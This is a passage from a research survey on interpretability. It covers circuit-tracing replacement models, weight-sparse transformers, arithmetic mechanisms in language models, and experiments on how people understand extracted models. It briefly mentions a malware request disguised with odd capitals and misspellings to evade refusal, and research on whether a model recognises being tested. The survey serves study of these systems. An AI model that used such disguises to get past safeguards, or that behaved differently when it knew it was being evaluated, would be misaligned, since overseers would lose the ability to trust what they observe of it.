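The largest replacement for the research model predicted the same next token as the original 50 percent of the time. The test left out the easiest predictions by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

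To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement by copying the attention pattern from the original model's run and adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match however poor the features are, so it is not evidence that the features are right. An error term also affects later features, but the replacement does not explain where the error term came from.

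With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph. When the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph had three main paths, which started at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features for producing its first letter in the right position, and these activate features for producing "DAG".

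A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. They score the result by completeness, roughly the share of the important influences that comes from the features still in the graph. Even explanations of one predicted token form a Pareto front, with smaller graphs being less complete. For another acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

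The graphs do not show why the model attends to one word and not another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of features marking option B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In another case, someone disguised a request for malware with odd capital letters and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

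Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model and measuring the effects. The predicted and measured influences of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. They also warn that a replacement model could reproduce every output on its training data by a different mechanism from the original's and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman and colleagues observed this kind of failure in their simplified transformers.

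Graphs for single prompts are also hard to combine into a general rule. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Other groups have since adopted the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a public version of the software, tested on models with up to 14 billion weights.

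### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the original model simpler instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a probability of about 86 percent on average. During this search, they held the rest of the network at its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, transformers that predict code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest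 of the network intact severely reduced performance on its task.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on both kinds of mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another task was to decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Making a nested list very long should therefore cause a mistake by lowering the average, and adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list should cause one by raising it. Both changes caused mistakes in the full model, and long lists also did so in dense models of similar ability.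 The explanation had correctly predicted mistakes nobody had looked for, which is much stronger evidence for it than fitting known answers. Huang and colleagues' bracket program also uses an average, but it avoids the problem with long inputs by comparing the average with the share of start markers, which shrinks at the same rate.

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance.

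The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect to train a leading model this way.

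They therefore tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal activity at every stage. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model represents something similar at the corresponding stage, but not that it uses the same circuit. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

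In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many single weights have a short description that holds across all kinds of text. For each weight, they found the places where setting it to zero changed the predictions most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a Python function.

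The test measured how much the loss rose when a weight was removed everywhere. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of that rise, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25 percent. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions.

| Model | Rule passes on the text used to find it | Rule reliably passes on new text |
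|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to non-zero weights in the feed-forward blocks. A search through 100 candidates can easily find a rule that fits by chance, as the large drop on new text shows. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters and leaves its contribution unexplained.

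### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Arithmetic is a useful test for language models because short programs for it are well known. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers first found the parts of each model that mattered for such prompts. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to achieve nearly all of the model's performance on a given operation.

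Many of these neurons follow simple partial rules. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to particular digits or to two equal inputs. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, combining the rule for results between 150 and 180 with a rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding a rule for results between 140 and 160 would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

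They matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. This figure is somewhat generous, because they chose the types after looking at the neurons and accepted an overlap of 60 percent. Disabling neurons was a better test. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for each prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

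A lack of relevant rules does not explain the models' mistakes. On the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong, more rule-following neurons applied on average than on those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

If this account is right, "x − y" describes most of the model's answers but not how the model computes them. A faithful description would have to list thousands of neurons for each operation, but it would also predict some of the model's mistakes, which "x − y" cannot.

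Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They found that the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle for T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one for T = 2 shows whether the number is even. Together with the number's size, the circles form a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, much like the Clock method in networks that add modulo a prime. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

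To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted information about the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer. The last column gives the results for a general-purpose compression that also keeps nine numbers but doesn't assume a helix.

| Task | Model's full internal state | Helix | General compression |
|---|---|---|---|
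| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix is the best short description for addition and subtraction, but general compression does better on the other three tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that number representations may have further structure. GPT-J gets only 80.5 percent of the additions right, so it cannot be carrying out the Clock method exactly.

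The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 implements a partial rule, and it can do so using the circle for T = 10. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found a mechanism between the two accounts. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another finds the last digit using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Suppressing the rough path left the last-digit path intact. Some features, such as one for sums starting with 95, do not fit the circles. Ameisen and colleagues call the mechanism a "Graph of Heuristics" because the simple rules feed into more precise ones.

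Later work supports parts of both accounts. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that each of three Llama models uses a common core of rule-following neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the errors. But the neurons are in late layers and their activity may already contain the answer, so this is weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems.

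*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month three months after November, for example, it would add 11 and 3 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The researchers traced part of this mechanism to 28 neurons. Because the mechanism is so compact and so widely used, it is probably not a collection of unrelated tricks.

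Training also affects which method a network learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication represents the carried digit explicitly if the digits are separated by spaces. The paper suggests that large language models rely on partial rules because their training data never required them to carry systematically. In November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reported that there was still no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or rely mostly on memory and partial rules. It also questioned whether the addition circuits found by then were unique or faithful, because addition requires carrying and researchers had not shown that models use the carry information they contain.

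These studies do not establish how the strongest models calculate. Nikankin and colleagues saw the same effects in Llama3-70B, and Ameisen and colleagues studied Haiku, but both models are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models also often write out their reasoning, so they can store a carried digit in the text instead of in their internal activations.

### The dispute over complete explanation

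Ameisen and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as a set of readable units and connections that are valid for every input. They say that their graphs fall short of this because each covers only one prompt. They also examined prompt-independent connections between features. These made sense for the addition of small numbers, but most others were hard to understand.

The team of Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks related to the safety of current models. Nanda explained the reasons for this change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One example behind it was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when someone is testing it, a question that doesn't require a full account of the model.

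This change is understandable, because the replacement models built so far miss much of the original computation, and sparse training still takes too much compute for a leading model. But these are failures of particular methods and do not prove that a complete explanation is impossible. The theorems on the minimum length of a faithful explanation do not prove this either, because they allow the explanation to be long.

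Gao and colleagues still aim to understand models completely. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. If sparse and dense models share circuit patterns, researchers would know what to look for in stronger models. They accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit the approach.

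The best argument for completeness is that a partial explanation can leave out what matters. In the disguised malware request, the error terms covered the words researchers most needed to understand. A full explanation could also justify trusting a model in untested situations. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition circuit gives us reason to expect correct answers on new problems, as long as that circuit continues to control the output. To be confident that it will, we would also need to know that no other mechanism takes over on unusual inputs.

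People disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation. If a person has to understand all of it, thousands of partial rules for arithmetic alone are too many. Gao and colleagues expect to need automated tools for large circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it may one day be enough for an AI to understand the features. A long explanation could be useful if software could search it for, say, every circuit that affects whether a model refuses a request. People would still need a way to check that the software had interpreted those circuits correctly.

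Gao and colleagues also propose training a sparse model, linked to a leading model, only on text that involves an important behaviour such as deception. The narrower aim would be to explain that behaviour in detail without explaining the whole leading model.

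## Experiments with people who use extracted models

Researchers count leaves, terms and lines because they assume that people find smaller models easier to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026), for example, treats the number of nodes in a tree, or of non-zero coefficients in a linear model, as a bound on the mental effort of understanding it. Other researchers have tested the assumption by giving people short models and measuring how well they predict the output, how long they take, and whether they notice mistakes. In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the short model by hand or fitted it directly to data instead of extracting it from a neural network. The results are still relevant to extraction, because where a rule came from doesn't affect how easy it is to read.

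### Small models with visible coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All four versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

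In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely, because their own estimates were less accurate than its predictions.

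Seeing the model's coefficients also made people worse at correcting its mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same results.

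Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the coefficients no longer did harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, but it largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

### Surrogates for a neural network

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested surrogates, simple models that stand in for an actual network. They trained small networks to classify wines as good or bad and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, from six inputs each. They showed 340 online participants a decision tree, a linear model, or a mixture of the two, and asked them to predict the network's answers. The surrogates agreed with the network on 90 percent of the cases in the experiment.

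When people could see the tree, they predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine. Applying the tree perfectly would have given 90 percent, so people's mistakes in reading the tree lowered their accuracy at least as much as the tree's own mismatches with the network did. When they had to remember the tree, they scored 63.9 percent on both datasets, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

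Neither trees nor linear models were better overall. For mushrooms, people did much worse with the linear model in view (65.6 percent) than with the tree in view. For wine, they did better when remembering the linear model (72.3 percent) than the tree. The size of the surrogate had no significant effect, but the experiment compared only trees two and three levels deep, and linear models with three and six coefficients. With 12 groups of about 28 people, it could also have missed a modest effect.

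In a second task, people tried to change one input so that the network's answer flipped. For wine, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with the linear model and 26.8 percent with the tree. They failed partly because the surrogates switched answers at different points from the network. Moving a value just past the tree's threshold changes the tree's answer but may leave the network's unchanged. A surrogate with high fidelity on ordinary cases may therefore still be a poor guide to what would change the network's answer.

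### Which kinds of length slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied several kinds of length separately. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who met their criteria, which mainly meant passing a set of practice questions. Participants used rules written by hand to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some rule sets defined intermediate concepts and used them in later rules, as if "bad weather" were defined as "rainy or windy". The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

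| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The effect of repetition could be due to chance, and the effects of the first two changes were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Going from two lines to ten slowed people down less than adding two concepts did. Naming a concept shortens the rules that use it, but people were slower with named concepts, so judging the versions only by the length of each rule would favour the one that takes longer to use.

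None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of this study, did find a small drop in accuracy with longer explanations.

The form of the rules may also matter. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who made the most mistakes with a list in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. The models came from different algorithms, so the ordering of the rules may not be the only reason.

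People do not consistently prefer short rules either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports a crowdsourced experiment on four datasets. Participants judged longer rules more plausible on two datasets and did not clearly favour shorter rules on any. However, finding a rule plausible is different from understanding it.

### Formulas and programs

For formulas, the kind of operation seems to matter much more than the number of nodes. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, whom they reached through universities, Reddit and Twitter. One question gave the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) and asked for its approximate value at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, which is −41. Others asked about properties, such as whether a function stays within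 limits. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted a simple model to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 · nodes − 0.5 · operations − 3.4 · non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 · nestings

Non-arithmetic operations include sines, cosines and roots, and a nesting is one of these directly inside another. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ has seven nodes and a predicted score of 76, while sin(cos(x)) has three nodes and a predicted score of 66. Putting a sine around a cosine lowers the predicted score by 8.6 points, about as much as adding ten more variables to a sum. A search that minimises the number of nodes, as symbolic regression usually does, would rank sin(cos(x)) ahead of the sum despite its lower predicted score.

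The fitted model explains only about half of the variation in scores, so it is a rough guide. Virgolin and colleagues also used it instead of length to measure simplicity in a formula search on 13 datasets. At the same point on the trade-off between error and simplicity, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate as those from a search that minimised length.

Software researchers have also had trouble finding measures of code that predict how well people understand it. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes an experiment with professional developers in which none of 121 measures, including the number of lines, accurately captured how well people understood code. Brain-scan studies have given mixed results. The same paper cites one in which line counts had the weakest correlation with programmers' concentration, while *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software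 Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!* (2022) cites another, with 19 participants, in which line counts predicted mental effort well. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) concludes that the relationship between such measures and human behaviour is weak at best.

### Fidelity and misplaced trust

A more faithful explanation should help people more, but small differences in fidelity may not matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues showed 200 people graphs of measurements over time, highlighting the part that a simulated AI supposedly relied on. The highlighting overlapped with the part it actually relied on by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers in 20 more rounds.

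Participants did worse with highlighting at 70 percent than at 100 percent, but no worse at 55 percent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Highlighting is not an extracted model, so these percentages do not apply to trees or formulas.

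High fidelity can also mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the other two facts. They wrote it as readable rules so that they could show it to some of the students, while others saw one of three surrogates. All 41 students in this part of the study said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

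| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail and court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail and court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

A surrogate can look fairer than the model it approximates because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. The surrogate can leave out race and gender and still reproduce nearly all of the model's answers. In the extreme case, where two inputs always have the same value, the surrogate can use one while the model uses the other, and its fidelity will still be perfect.

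Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9 and 88 percent is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the surrogates to mislead, so the experiment does not show how often surrogates mislead people unintentionally. This could happen, though, because an algorithm that searches for a short surrogate could leave out race if other inputs already predict the model's answers. One remedy may be to let people ask for different surrogates, such as one that shows how the model treats each race. Of six further students who could do this, only one trusted the model.

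### Rules as instructions

The clearest benefits come from experiments in which people used extracted rules to make their own decisions. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) developed an algorithm that turns strategies a computer has learned by trial and error into flowcharts. The strategies were for deciding which information to look up before making a plan. In three large online experiments, each with a different planning problem, people who received a flowchart planned better and made better decisions. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts helped more than training people with feedback on their mistakes. A follow-up, *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), found improvements in both of its tasks.

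The algorithm looks for a simple rule that performs well and describes as many examples of the learned strategy as possible, and it can leave out examples that do not fit. The flowcharts are therefore good advice but may not fully describe what the computer learned.

### What size measures miss

For some tasks, the number of steps a person has to carry out matters more than the total size of the model. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes a study in which models became harder to interpret as people had to do more operations in their heads. The tree for ten-input parity has 1,024 leaves, but a person needs only ten tests to work out its answer for one case. To understand what the tree does in general, they have to notice a pattern across all the leaves.

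Familiarity with what an algorithm measures also affects how well people predict it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. They did little better than chance when the algorithm counted words like "I" and "we", even though that rule is trivial to write down. They were right at least about 80 percent of the time when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality or by how factual they sounded.

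Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm if it follows a single idea that comes readily to mind and applies it as they would. Participants' predictions were right 85 percent of the time on average for algorithms that the researchers had classified this way in advance, and 54 percent for the rest. Participants had to guess the rule, whereas readers of an extracted model can see it. Those who had worked out the rule exactly were right 97.5 percent of the time, so a short rule can be easy to apply even when it is hard to discover.

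The number of leaves, terms or lines in a model is therefore a crude measure of how well people can understand it. These counts are good enough to rule out a list of 12,802 rules, but not to choose between two models of similar size. Unfamiliar concepts, nested functions and the reader's task can easily matter more than a few extra lines.

Most of this evidence comes from laypeople working with a handful of inputs for less than an hour. Specialists might cope with much longer models, or notice mistakes that laypeople miss. The law students were the closest to specialists among the participants, and no published experiment seems to have compared scientists or clinicians working with and without a formula extracted from a network. Grundner and colleagues found and corrected an error by reading their cloud formula, but this is a single case with no comparison group.

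Experiments with people are also slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict a network's answers without using the explanation. When that happens, their success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.
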